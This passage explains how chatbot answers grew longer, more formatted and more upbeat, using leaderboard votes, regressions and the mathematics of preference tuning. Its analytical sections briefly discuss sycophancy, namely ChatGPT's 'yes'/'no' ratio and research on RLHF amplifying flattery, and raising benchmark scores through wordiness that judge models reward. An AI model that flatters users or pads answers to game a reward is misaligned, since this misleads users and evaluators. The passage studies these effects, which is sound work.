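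To compare models more fairly, Caoui used a regression that estimates how much each model's answers differ from those of a reference group, after adjusting for the topic and the time of year. The reference group consists of models from smaller developers and from companies that don't sell to North American consumers.

xAI's and Google's models wrote the longest answers, followed by OpenAI's, while Anthropic's were consistently shorter. Even at Anthropic, though, the longest answers came from the newest models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. Tables varied still more. OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini put one in roughly 30 to 40 per cent of their answers and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in 24 per cent, whereas Anthropic's models hardly used them.

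OpenAI's, Google's and Meta's newer models tended to be more upbeat than their older ones, while Anthropic's barely changed. OpenAI's and Google's also became more assertive. Both of Meta's Llama 3 models from April 2024, however, were more upbeat than the ordinary versions of Llama 4 a year later. An experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick was the most upbeat Meta model and also wrote the longest answers.

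The regression includes some models from 2023 that were still on the site in summer 2024, so it goes back further than the averages do. Of the 16 OpenAI models, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 used the fewest headings and bold spans, and only GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote shorter answers. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o used the most of both. Among the models in between, headings and bold roughly increased with release date, although the August 2024 version of GPT-4o used less of both than the May version.

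A model that took part only in 2025 answered only prompts from 2025, so in these comparisons an effect of those prompts could be mistaken for a trait of the model. Controlling for topic helps, but beyond that, the regression can separate the effect of the period from that of the model only through the few models that answered prompts in both periods. Those models would also allow a good direct test. A dated version of a model doesn't change, so if its answers on Chatbot Arena grew longer between 2024 and 2025, the cause must be the users or the site.

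### How far to trust the tone figures

The finding that positive sentiment rose from 12 to 18 per cent of answers depends entirely on the judge model's labels. Caoui set the model to give identical answers the same label every time, which makes the labels repeatable but not necessarily right. The draft doesn't compare them with human readers' judgements.

*ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared a model's labels with human ones on a simpler task, sorting users' messages into 24 topics. Two of the researchers independently labelled 100 English messages. Their agreement was substantial, scoring 0.70 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. After they resolved their differences, the model's labels matched theirs for 82 per cent of the messages. Tone is probably harder to label, since readers may disagree about whether a page of tax advice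 counts as positive because it includes "Happy to help!"

The trend can hold even if the judge makes errors. As long as the error rates stay the same and the judge does better than chance, errors make a real change look smaller and can't create one. Suppose the judge correctly flags 80 per cent of upbeat answers and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others. A measured rise from 12 to 18 per cent would then correspond to a true rise from about 9 to about 17 per cent, or eight percentage points instead of six.

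The error rates may not have stayed the same, because a longer answer has more places for a warm phrase and the judge might label the whole answer positive because of one sentence. If warm phrases were spread evenly through the text and one was enough to earn the label, the calculation used earlier for emojis shows that length alone would have raised the share of positive answers from 12 per cent to about 20, more than the actual rise. The true effect of length is surely smaller, since praise usually comes in the first line and offers of help in the last. The possible effect is still a reason to treat the increase in positive sentiment as the least certain of the changes in the table.

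Emojis are easier to count, and their use rose far more. But only some convey tone, such as a smiling face that adds warmth at the end of a greeting. Others are formatting, such as green check marks used as bullet points.

### Earlier logs, from 2023

Large public logs from 2023 also exist, but comparisons between them have mostly been limited to length. Yan and colleagues measured several collections in the same units, using the Llama 2 tokenizer.

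| Collection | Where the conversations come from | Average tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Chatbot Arena and the demo page of Vicuna, an early open model | 216 |
| ShareGPT | ChatGPT conversations that users shared | 348 |
| WildChat | A free website giving access to ChatGPT models | 520 |
| ShareChat, ChatGPT only | Public links to ChatGPT conversations, 2023 to 2025 | 1,230 |

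LMSYS-Chat-1M, which dates from 2023, is the closest available match for an earlier point in the Chatbot Arena series. With it included, average answer length rises from 216 tokens in 2023 to 563 in 2024 and 995 in 2025. The 2023 figure was counted with Llama 2's tokenizer, which tends to split text into more tokens than newer ones do, so it may be a little too high and the growth even larger. But the 25 models in the 2023 data included many small open ones. Some of these probably wrote short answers because they were weak, so the growth from 2023 to 2024 partly reflects a change in the quality of the available models.

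The other collections are harder to date. WildChat's largest release runs from April 2023 to July 2025 and, as *Worth the Wait?* (2026) describes, covers OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1 mini and o1. Its average answer length of 520 tokens combines all of these models. Its users also wrote unusually long messages, averaging 1,993 tokens compared with 70 in LMSYS-Chat-1M, so many must have been pasting in long documents or instructions.

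WildChat would still be a good dataset for measuring style in 2023, because every reply has a timestamp, the site offered models from a single company, and the full text is public. Anyone could count headings, bold spans and emojis by month and compare replies to the same kinds of prompt across successive models. The average lengths above don't measure how densely formatted answers were in 2023, and the best evidence on that is still the few 2023 models in the regression.

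ShareChat's public links also allow a comparison between companies' own apps. ChatGPT's answers averaged 1,230 tokens, Grok's 1,142, Gemini's 803 and Claude's 576. Claude's were again much shorter than ChatGPT's, although only 946 conversations with Claude were available. Gemini's were also shorter than ChatGPT's, whereas on Chatbot Arena they were longer. The apps add their own system prompts, and people use them for different purposes. Yan and colleagues found that technical help made up a larger share of requests to Claude than to any of the other services.

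### What ChatGPT users saw

Logs from ChatGPT are a useful check on data from Chatbot Arena, which most people have never used. Caoui notes that Arena's visitors include many researchers, engineers and early adopters, and that coding and maths made up 21 per cent of their conversations. Among ordinary ChatGPT users, coding and maths fell from 12 per cent of conversations in 2024 to about 5 per cent in 2025.

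In 2025, the *Washington Post* assembled a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users had shared through public links and the Internet Archive had saved. The collection runs from June 2024 to August 2025, according to Slashdot's *Analyzing 47,000 ChatGPT Conversations Shows Echo Chambers, Sensitive Data*.

A separate *Post* analysis covered the wording of more than 300,000 ChatGPT messages up to July 2025. According to RTÉ's *How to detect text which has been written by ChatGPT*, 70 per cent of them contained an emoji and about a third contained the green check mark. Over the period, ChatGPT used more dashes, more informal contractions such as "it's" and "you're", and more sentences of the form "not just X, but Y". It used the word "delve", which many people had long taken as a sign of machine-written text, less often.

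The 70 per cent is much higher than the 15 per cent of Chatbot Arena answers that contained an emoji in 2025. Several differences could contribute to the gap. The Chatbot Arena figure averages over all companies, including Anthropic, whose models use little formatting. In its app, ChatGPT runs with OpenAI's system prompt and may pick up a user's chatty style over many turns. People also choose which conversations to share, and may prefer lively ones. Both figures show that emojis had become common by 2025, but neither is a good estimate of how often an ordinary ChatGPT user saw one.

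The changes in wording are better evidence about drift because they happened within one product in little more than a year. They suggest that ChatGPT became more conversational, consistent with the more upbeat OpenAI models on Chatbot Arena. But users' topics also changed over those months, and more casual requests would also lead to more contractions.

Gizmodo reports that in the *Post*'s collection, ChatGPT began about 17,500 answers with "yes", "correct" or something similar, roughly ten times as many as it began with "no" or "wrong". People tend to ask for confirmation of things they have good reason to believe, and then "yes" is the right answer, so the ratio is weak evidence of flattery, though it is often read that way. A single total for the whole period also can't show whether ChatGPT became more agreeable. That would require comparing the ratio across months and checking how often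 the "yes" was wrong.

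## Which styles voters prefer

Preference tuning can push models towards a style only if the judges favour that style. Leaderboard votes are good evidence of what people favour, because each vote records a choice between two answers to the same prompt. But raw votes can mislead, because if the models that write the longest answers are also the most accurate, long answers will win often even if voters don't care about length.

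### Adding style to the vote model

Style control deals with part of that problem. It adds the differences in style between the two answers to the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_f \gamma_f \Delta_f)}}$$

Here $\Delta_f$ is the difference between the two answers in style feature $f$, for example how much longer A's answer is than B's, and $\gamma_f$ is the weight of that feature in the votes. The two β terms are still the models' strengths, now with style held fixed. The regression can separate strength from style because a model's answer is longer than its opponent's in some comparisons and shorter in others. If the model wins more often when its answer is longer, the regression attributes the extra wins to length, and it attributes wins that don't depend on length to the model's strength.

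LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, from August 2024, covered length and the numbers of headings, lists and bold spans. For each feature, LMSYS divided the difference between two answers by their total, so 40 tokens against 20 counts as a large difference and 520 against 500 as a tiny one. It then rescaled the differences so that each coefficient corresponds to a difference of one standard deviation, which is roughly a typical difference.

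The coefficient for length was 0.249. Raising *e* to that power gives 1.28, so an answer one standard deviation longer had 28 per cent higher odds of winning, other things being equal. Between two equally strong models, the extra length raised the chance of winning from 50 to 56 per cent, which is worth about 43 points on the chess scale.

*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) added emojis and tone to the same regression. The table converts both sets of coefficients into changes in the odds of winning per standard deviation.

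| Feature | August 2024 | August 2024, leaving out length | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | +28% | – | +27% |
| Lists | +3.1% | +11.7% | +2.0% |
| Headings | +2.4% | +4.5% | +2.9% |
| Bold spans | +1.9% | +5.8% | +1.4% |
| Emojis | – | – | −0.4% |

Length mattered far more than formatting in both years. Leaving length out of the 2024 regression made lists look almost four times as important, because long answers tend to contain more lists and the regression then attributed effects of length to lists. Leaving out formatting only raised the coefficient for length from 0.249 to 0.267.

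Even small coefficients could change a model's rank if its formatting was consistently unusual. Claude 3 Opus, which like other Claude models used little formatting, rose from 16th to 14th when LMSYS adjusted for length alone, and to 10th when it also adjusted for formatting. After the full adjustment, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th. The top model, a version of GPT-4o, stayed first.

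### Tone and emojis

The 2025 analysis used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to label the tone of answers. The coefficients were 0.029 for very positive answers, 0.015 for positive, −0.026 for neutral and −0.043 for negative. Voters therefore tended to prefer positive answers, but these coefficients were much smaller than the 0.238 for length, and the post gives no margins of error.

The differences look larger in the raw win rates, where very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 per cent of the time and positive answers beat them 59 per cent of the time. These rates don't adjust for which models wrote the answers, so they also include any advantage in quality that the more cheerful models had. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54 per cent of the time. Chen, Chiang and colleagues suggest that this comes from people who ask a model to make fun of them and vote for the one that does.

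The spread of emojis is harder to explain by voters' preferences. Emojis spread faster than any other measured feature in Chatbot Arena's logs between 2024 and 2025, but voters showed no preference for them once the regression controlled for tone and formatting. Training on votes could still have made emojis more common as a side effect, if cheerful answers won and happened to contain them.

### French votes on formatting and length

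The most detailed analysis of formatting is *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), which uses votes from Compar:IA. The French government launched this leaderboard in October 2024, and it works much like Chatbot Arena. The analysis covers French-language votes up to July 2026, excluding ties. The researchers reconstructed the text that each user had seen when voting, so that later turns of the conversation couldn't affect the counts.

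Their formatting regression covers 137,113 contests between 116 models. They ran it with each feature alone and with all five together, then added length and several measures of language. The last step needed more measurements for each answer, which reduced the sample to 127,092 contests.

| Feature | Alone | With other formatting | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
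| Headings | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% (not significant) |
| Emojis | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% (not significant) | +2.4% |
| Length | – | – | +8.3% |

Each figure is again the change in the odds of winning for a difference of one standard deviation. Bold text has the largest coefficient of any formatting feature at each step. In the full regression, one standard deviation more bold text would raise an answer's chance of winning from 50 to 52.6 per cent.

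Most of voters' apparent preference for lists disappears when the regression also includes other features. Answers with many list items are usually longer and have bold labels and headings, so a regression on lists alone attributes the combined effect of all these features to lists. But when several features almost always occur together, there is little evidence for separating their effects, and the estimates can change with small changes to the method. Zilinskas and colleagues therefore warn against reading any one estimate as that feature's own contribution. They also tested whether particular combinations, such as bold text inside headed sections, did better than the sum of their separate effects, and found no reliable evidence that they did.

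The 8.3 per cent for length can't be compared directly with Chatbot Arena's 28 per cent because the two numbers are on different scales. The French analysis used the plain difference in tokens, so an extra 300 tokens counts the same whether the other answer has 100 tokens or 2,000. Length mattered much more among short answers. One standard deviation more length went with 45 per cent higher odds of winning for answers below the median length, and 6 per cent higher odds for those above it.

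The full regression includes another measure that overlaps with length, the type-token ratio. This is the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words, and it falls as a text grows because common words repeat. Answers with a lower ratio won more often, with a coefficient of −26 per cent, and part of that effect is surely due to length. The 8.3 per cent figure for length therefore probably understates how strongly length was associated with winning.

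Calculating the ratio over 50 words at a time avoids this problem and makes it almost unrelated to length. Answers with more varied vocabulary on this measure had 16.8 per cent higher odds of winning, a larger increase than for bold text. Voters evidently responded to wording as well as layout, although varied vocabulary may partly reflect more specific content.

Bold text was associated with higher odds of winning in all 14 subjects examined, from 15 per cent higher in education to 64 per cent higher in politics, with wide margins of error for the smaller subjects. The type of task mattered more than the subject. The coefficient for bold was +39 per cent for advice and +35 per cent for summaries, but −12 per cent for translation, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero. Code blocks helped in requests for code and hurt in requests for writing. Prompts were sorted by task using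 untested keyword rules that left a third of them unclassified, so these results are rough, but they suggest that voters liked formatting mostly where it was useful.

Voters' preference for bold was also much weaker in longer conversations. In the full regression, bold raised the odds by 15.8 per cent when the user voted after one answer from each model, but by only 3.1 per cent after two or more. One possible explanation is that layout influences people most when they have little else to judge by. Another is that users who choose to continue have different tasks or tastes. Since 89 per cent of the votes came after a single answer from each model, the overall results mostly reflect first impressions.

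### Votes inside a chat product

People visit Compar:IA and Chatbot Arena to compare models, but the votes in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) come from people who were using a chat app for their own purposes. The app occasionally asks a user to compare the next answer from their current model with one from another model, without naming either. The conversation then continues from the winning answer.

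These users also preferred longer and more heavily formatted answers. When two answers differed by 2,000 tokens, the longer one won 67 per cent of the time and the shorter one 20 per cent, so the remaining 13 per cent or so must be ties. That is a very large gap in length, and these raw win rates also reflect differences in the models' quality. After Scale AI controlled for length, Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the wordiest models, dropped from first place to fourth.

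OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini often answered without Markdown when Scale AI called them through OpenAI's API, and they ranked low. Adjusting for Markdown moved o3 from ninth to fifth. On Chatbot Arena, the same models put tables in a large share of their answers, so their formatting must depend on how an operator sets them up.

Slower answers also did better with voters once the regression accounted for length and formatting. Scale AI suggests that people see a wait as a sign of careful thought, but acknowledges that some unmeasured difference between the models could explain the result.

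About 60 per cent of the participants voted three times or fewer, which makes them look more like casual users than leaderboard enthusiasts. They were still an unusual group, because about 89 per cent had a college education and Scale AI had their CVs, which it used to classify their education and which an ordinary consumer app wouldn't have. The report doesn't give the style coefficients, so these votes support the direction of the preference but don't help estimate its strength.

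### Length control for judge models

The idea of using a regression to correct for style came from tests without human voters. AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which a language model compares a new model's answers with a reference model's and picks the better ones. Such judges also tend to favour long answers, so a developer could raise a model's score by making it wordier. In 2024 Yann Dubois and colleagues introduced length-controlled AlpacaEval, which estimates how often the model would win if both answers were the same length. LMSYS adapted the approach to human votes later that year.

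The two methods measure length differently. Length-controlled AlpacaEval uses

$$\tanh\left(\frac{\text{length}_A - \text{length}_B}{\sigma}\right)$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the length differences. The tanh function flattens out for large values. If σ is 300 tokens, an extra 300 tokens counts as 0.76, an extra 600 as 0.96 and an extra 1,200 as almost exactly 1. A single enormous answer therefore can't dominate the estimate. Unlike LMSYS's formula, though, this one treats 400 tokens against 100 the same as 1,500 against 1,200.

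### Whether longer answers are simply better

All these coefficients describe associations between style and people's votes. They don't show how a model would change if a developer trained it on those votes. They also don't establish that style caused the votes, because a longer answer may win by being more complete.

Controlling for the models' strengths only partly answers this objection. Each β measures a model's average strength, but the same model answers some prompts better than others. If its better answers tend to be longer, the estimated effect of length will include some of the effect of quality. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where a model that writes out its working produces a longer answer and is also more likely to get it right.

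Liu (2026) tried to address the objection by looking at closely matched models. This blog analysis uses about 98,000 contests from Chatbot Arena's 2025 data and describes each answer by eleven features, including word count, bold text, paragraphs, hedging and a score for flattery. A regression using only these features, with no information about content, predicted the winner with an AUC of 0.656. The AUC is the chance that the regression scores a randomly chosen win above a randomly chosen loss, so guessing would give 0.5 and perfect prediction 1.

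Liu then sorted the contests by the gap between the two models' overall win rates. When the gap was large, style and win rates predicted the result about equally well, each with an AUC of about 0.73. When the models were within five percentage points of each other, the AUC fell to 0.585 for style and 0.53 for win rates. Length also mattered much less in these close contests, where its coefficient fell from 0.58 to 0.14, while paragraphs and bullet points mattered more.

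The drop for length supports the objection, since it suggests that much of length's apparent advantage came from stronger models writing longer answers. Style still had some predictive power after that, which is evidence that it isn't purely a stand-in for the models' overall strength. An AUC of 0.585 is too close to guessing to support Liu's conclusion that formatting decides the winner between evenly matched models. It also means little that style predicted close contests better than win rates did, because selecting models with similar win rates removes nearly all the information those rates could provide without making the answers' styles similar. And two equally strong models can still give answers of unequal quality to a particular prompt.

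Liu also reports that the style features explain only about 4 per cent of the variation in votes. This figure is McFadden's R², which isn't really a share of variation and is low even for useful predictions when the outcomes are uncertain. If every contest had true odds of 60 to 40, a formula that always identified the favourite would score only about 0.03. Liu's 0.044 is therefore compatible with a modest but real influence of style.

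The flattery score did not predict wins. If flattery made no difference, chance would produce a result at least as strong 72 per cent of the time. Liu doesn't explain how the score works, so it may be a poor measure. The result doesn't contradict the earlier finding on tone, because an answer can be friendly without flattering anyone.

Zilinskas and colleagues compared Compar:IA's rankings with seven benchmarks whose questions have right answers. Removing the influence of formatting from the rankings slightly weakened their agreement with all seven. The correlation with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, fell from 0.717 to 0.703. If formatting only fooled voters, the agreement should have become stronger.

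None of the seven changes was large enough to rule out chance, and each comparison covered only 10 to 38 models. The comparison with Epoch's index also lacked the models that moved most on the live site. GPT-5.3, for example, ranks 47th on the live site without style control and first with it. Still, the result doesn't support the assumption that a style-controlled ranking is a purer measure of ability. Models that people preferred also used more formatting on average, so adjusting for formatting may take away some credit they deserved.

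An experiment could separate these explanations by showing people the same content with randomly assigned formatting. LMSYS and Zilinskas et al. both recommend this. It would work less well for length, since shortening an answer usually removes some of its content.

### How much users gained from presentation

Caoui, who counted style features to show how answers changed between 2024 and 2025, also estimated how much users valued those changes. The estimates come from a demand model, which economists use to infer from people's choices how much they value each property of a product. It includes each answer's style features, benchmark scores for the AI model that wrote it, and the option of rejecting both answers as bad.

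For a user with average tastes and an average prompt, a table raised an answer's odds of winning by about 23 per cent, and an extra 1,200 tokens (one standard deviation) roughly doubled the odds. By comparison, ten more points on a 100-point index of benchmark results raised the odds by about 41 per cent. Hedged answers lost votes on every kind of task. Tables helped most when people wanted information or practical advice, and could hurt in writing tasks.

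Caoui then used these tastes to compare the models available in July 2024 and July 2025, with a mix of tasks like that of ChatGPT's users. On the demand model's scale, the average benefit to a user who picks the best model for each prompt rose from 4.60 to 6.35. If the 2025 models had kept their capabilities but presented their answers like the average 2024 model, the benefit would have reached only 5.66. Caoui therefore attributes 61 per cent of the total gain to capability and the other 39 per cent to tone, readability, length and formatting. For users who stick to one company's models, the share attributed to capability is 58 per cent.

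Presentation mattered more in some tasks than in others. It accounted for 44 per cent of the gain in practical guidance for people who switch between models and 47 per cent for those who stay with one company. In coding, it accounted for 29 to 32 per cent.

The split depends heavily on how Caoui classifies length. The main estimates count it entirely as presentation, although Caoui acknowledges that longer answers are probably also more complete and accurate. Counting some of the extra length as capability would raise capability's share. Caoui announces such a check in the December 2025 draft, but the draft doesn't yet include it.

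The number of models on offer pushes the estimate in the opposite direction. The draft lists 11 models for 2024 and 22 for 2025, and in this kind of demand model, having more models to choose from benefits users even if the new ones are no better than the old. Doubling the number adds the natural logarithm of 2, or 0.69, to the benefit, which is about two-thirds of the 1.06 that Caoui attributes to capability. That leaves only 0.37 for actual gains in capability, compared with 0.69 for presentation. The 61 per cent is therefore a poor guide to how much capability mattered relative to presentation.

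Caoui's estimates also show how much users disagree about style. The demand model assumes that each taste follows a bell curve across users and estimates its average and spread. For length, the average is 0.69 and the standard deviation 1.10, so about a quarter of users would rather have a shorter answer. For bold text, the average is only 0.10 and the standard deviation 0.68, so about 44 per cent would prefer less of it. About 47 per cent would prefer fewer emojis. These shares depend on the assumed bell curve, and most people in the data voted only once or twice, which makes individual tastes hard to measure. If the shares are roughly right, a model that follows the average vote will use more bold text and emojis than nearly half its users want.

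## How preference tuning amplifies a preference for style

Voters' preferences for style are fairly weak. On Chatbot Arena, a typical difference in length raised the longer answer's chance of winning only to about 56 per cent. But training on such votes pushes a model towards whatever scores best, so a slight advantage for length can make nearly all of its answers longer.

### From comparisons to a changed model

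Preference tuning starts with raters choosing between pairs of answers. Raters can reward length without meaning to. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) found that length carried more weight in people's ratings of answers than any other feature, although the survey of their priorities didn't mention it.

The developer then trains a reward model, which gives each answer $y$ a score $r(y)$. Training fits the scores to the raters' choices with the Bradley-Terry formula that leaderboards use, applied to individual answers instead of models. If longer answers win slightly more often, a reward model that adds a little to the score for every token will fit the choices better than one that ignores length.

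Finally, the developer trains the assistant to write answers with high scores. Pursuing the score alone tends to produce strange text that exploits the reward model's mistakes, so the usual objective includes a penalty for moving away from the original model $\pi_0$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

The first term is the average score of the tuned model $\pi$. The second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the tuned model's probabilities have moved from the original ones. The number β sets the price of moving, so a small β allows large changes. (It has nothing to do with the model strengths, also written β, in the leaderboard formula.)

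This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The tuned model's probability for an answer is its original probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), then divided by Z so that the probabilities of all answers add up to one. Because the reward is in the exponent, small differences in reward can become large differences in probability.

### A worked example

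Suppose the original model's answers average 400 tokens, their lengths follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 200, and the reward rises by 0.002 per token. An answer 100 tokens longer than another scores 0.2 higher, so it wins 1/(1 + e^−0.2), or 55 per cent, of comparisons.

Multiplying a bell curve by an exponential moves the curve without changing its width. The average length increases by

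$$\text{shift} = \frac{\text{slope} \times \text{variance}}{\beta} = \frac{0.002 \times 200^2}{\beta} = \frac{80}{\beta}$$

The average length rises from 400 tokens to 480 at β = 1 and to 1,200 at β = 0.1, although the raters' preference is the same in both cases.

A β of 0.1 is ordinary in published research, where values from 0.01 to 0.5 are common. But its effect depends on the scale of the reward. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out that multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten. Two reward models can therefore rank every pair of answers identically and still produce very different assistants with the same β.

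The example is simplified. Real answer lengths are skewed and can't be negative, and real rewards don't keep rising linearly with length. At β = 0.1, the new average is four standard deviations above the old one, a length the original model would exceed about once in 30,000 answers. The raters will have seen almost no answers that long, so the reward at that length is extrapolated. The formula also assumes that training reaches the optimal solution, but in practice training only approximates it.

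A version of the result holds without the bell curve. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that when tuning is gentle, the average of any feature shifts by its covariance with the reward, divided by β. (Covariance measures how strongly two quantities rise and fall together.) When preferences are weak and both answers in each pair come from the original model, that covariance is also roughly the gap in the feature between winning and losing answers. Tuning should therefore move the average by about

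$$\text{shift} \approx \frac{\text{average of winners} - \text{average of losers}}{\beta}$$

In the example, winning answers are about 74 tokens longer than losing ones, and tuning at β = 0.1 turns that into 800.

The effect is a little different for features that an answer either has or lacks. If an emoji adds 0.2 to the reward and β is 0.1, tuning multiplies the odds of an emoji by e², or 7.4. A model that used emojis in half its answers would then use them in 88 per cent, and one that used them in 2 per cent would rise to 13 per cent. A model that never used them still wouldn't, because tuning only multiplies the existing odds, which are zero.

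### How each training method uses the slope

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, in which the assistant writes n answers and the system keeps the one the reward model scores highest. If the reward depended only on length, the best of four answers would average about 206 tokens above the mean, however small the reward for each extra token, because only the order of the scores matters. If other qualities also contribute to the reward, with a standard deviation of 1 compared with 0.4 for length, the increase falls to about 76 tokens. Even the best of 100 answers would then average only about 186 tokens above the mean.

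Best-of-n can only select from what the model already writes, but a developer can train the model on the selected answers and repeat the process. Each later round then starts from a model that writes longer answers.

Reinforcement learning also trains the assistant on its own answers, using an algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) to make high-scoring ones more likely. As the answers get longer, the reward model still favours the longer ones among them.

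In DPO, the reward model is only implicit. Rearranging the exact solution expresses the reward through the probabilities of the tuned and original models, and substituting that into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a loss that the developer can minimise directly:

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)}\right)$$

Here $y_w$ is the winning answer, $y_l$ is the losing one and σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry formula. In the ideal case, DPO reaches the same tuned model as the two-stage method, and the same slope affects it. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that DPO also has its own sensitivity to length. The logarithm of an answer's probability is a sum over its tokens, so longer answers can change the loss more.

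### Length in the early experiments

In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues examined how much of the improvement from reinforcement learning came from longer answers. They tuned Llama-7B, a small open model, with PPO on three sets of preferences. WebGPT contains human judgements of long answers to general questions. Stack uses upvotes on answers to technical questions from Stack Exchange. In RLCD, a model wrote both the preferred and the rejected answers, under different instructions.

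To separate the effect of length from other changes, researchers grouped answers by length in 20-token ranges and compared rewards before and after tuning within each group. Any gain that disappeared in this comparison came from writing longer answers. They also repeated the training with a reward based only on how close an answer came to a target length.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
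| Pairs in which the longer answer was preferred | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of length and reward on the same prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before tuning | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after tuning | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the untuned model, ordinary reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the untuned model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

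On WebGPT, the raters' preference for longer answers was about as slight as in the worked example, yet tuning more than doubled the length of the answers, and nearly all of the gain in reward came from the added length. Much of the exaggeration had already happened in the reward model. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward models learned little from most pairs, and that their most confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly favoured the longer answer. Length was easy for the models to learn when the real reasons for a choice were hard to detect.

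The win rates in the last two rows come from OpenAI models acting as judges, which may favour length, but that can't be the whole explanation. On WebGPT, training for length alone produced answers that averaged 118 tokens and won 56 per cent of the time. Picking the longest of eight untuned answers produced an average of 141 tokens but won only 48 per cent of the time. Some of the added length from training was probably useful. The researchers suggest that the KL penalty ruled out repetitive padding, so the model had to write more descriptive answers to reach the target length.

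Tripling the KL penalty roughly tests the formula, which predicts that the increase in answer length will fall by two-thirds. On WebGPT, the increase fell by more than that, from 130 tokens to 20. On RLCD, answers stayed about as long as before. These mismatches aren't surprising, because the training only approximates the ideal solution.

Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) did a similar study of DPO in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. They trained Pythia 2.8B, another small model, on Anthropic's dialogue preferences and on human judgements of Reddit summaries, with β set to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05. In the dialogue data, preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. For summaries, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. The tuned models' answers were on average about twice as long as those in the training data, and they grew longer as β fell.

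The gap rule predicts roughly this result. The dialogue gap is 3.9 tokens, so tuning with β = 0.05 should add about 78 tokens to an average of roughly 78, doubling the length. For summaries, the same calculation gives an increase of 54 tokens on an average of about 37, or nearly 150 per cent. These predictions are rough, but they show that a preference too small to notice when reading the data can double the length of a model's answers.

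### Formatting and tone in raters and reward models

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues extended the question to formatting, first by comparing preferred and rejected answers in existing data. In an early set of Chatbot Arena votes, winning answers averaged 192 words and losing answers 160. On the AlpacaEval benchmark, where GPT-4 was the judge, the averages were 325 and 239. Human voters and GPT-4 also both tended to choose answers with bold text, lists, exclamation marks and an affirmative tone, but only GPT-4 favoured emojis and links.

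These comparisons don't separate style from quality, so the researchers also paired answers that had a particular feature with copies in which they removed only that feature. They made 200 pairs for each feature and recorded how often a judge or reward model chose the version with the feature, counting ties as half. A judge or model with no preference either way would score 50 per cent.

| Judge or reward model | Bold | Lists | Emojis | Exclamation marks | Affirmative tone |
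|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 80.5% | 88.8% |
| Skywork-Critic-8B | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% | 77.8% | 85.0% |
| Pairwise-model-8B | 97.0% | 93.5% | 70.5% | 64.3% | 47.8% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% | 34.5% | 28.5% |
| FsfairX-8B | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% | 28.5% | 59.5% |
| OffsetBias-8B | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% | 38.0% | 30.5% |

These percentages show how often a feature won, not by how much. If two answers are otherwise identical, even a tiny bonus for bold text is enough to make the bolded one win nearly every time. The table still matters for emojis, which spread quickly in assistants' answers even though Chatbot Arena's voters were indifferent to them. A developer who used GPT-4 Turbo or Skywork-Critic to choose training answers would have encouraged emojis even if people had no preference for them, while one who used FsfairX would have discouraged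 them.

Zhang and colleagues then tested how much biased data it takes to give a reward model a preference for a format. They removed every example with the formatting being tested from a set of GPT-4 ratings, then trained a reward model on the rest plus a small number of pairs in which the formatted answer always won.

| Biased pairs added | Formatted version chosen, lists | Formatted version chosen, bold |
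|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61.0% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% | 66.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88.0% |

The 0.7 per cent came to at most about 500 pairs. Bias was easier to introduce here than it would be in ordinary data, because the added pairs all showed the same preference and the rest of the data contained no evidence about lists or bold text. In real preference data, raters sometimes reject a list, and those choices would weaken the bias. The result mainly shows that a few consistent examples can determine how a reward model treats a rare feature.

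The researchers also used these reward models to tune Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO. The model already used a lot of bold text and lists, and tuning increased both, even with the reward model trained on data without bold or lists. This was probably because that reward model still slightly favoured bold. The size of the increase varied with the reward model's bias.

They also compared two ways of running DPO. The offline version trained once on answers from the original model. The online version split the prompts into three batches of 20,000, and after each batch the newly tuned model wrote the next answers and became the new reference for the KL penalty. After one batch, the online model already used about as much formatting as the offline model trained on all 60,000 prompts. After the next two, it used much more. PPO also produced more formatting than offline DPO.

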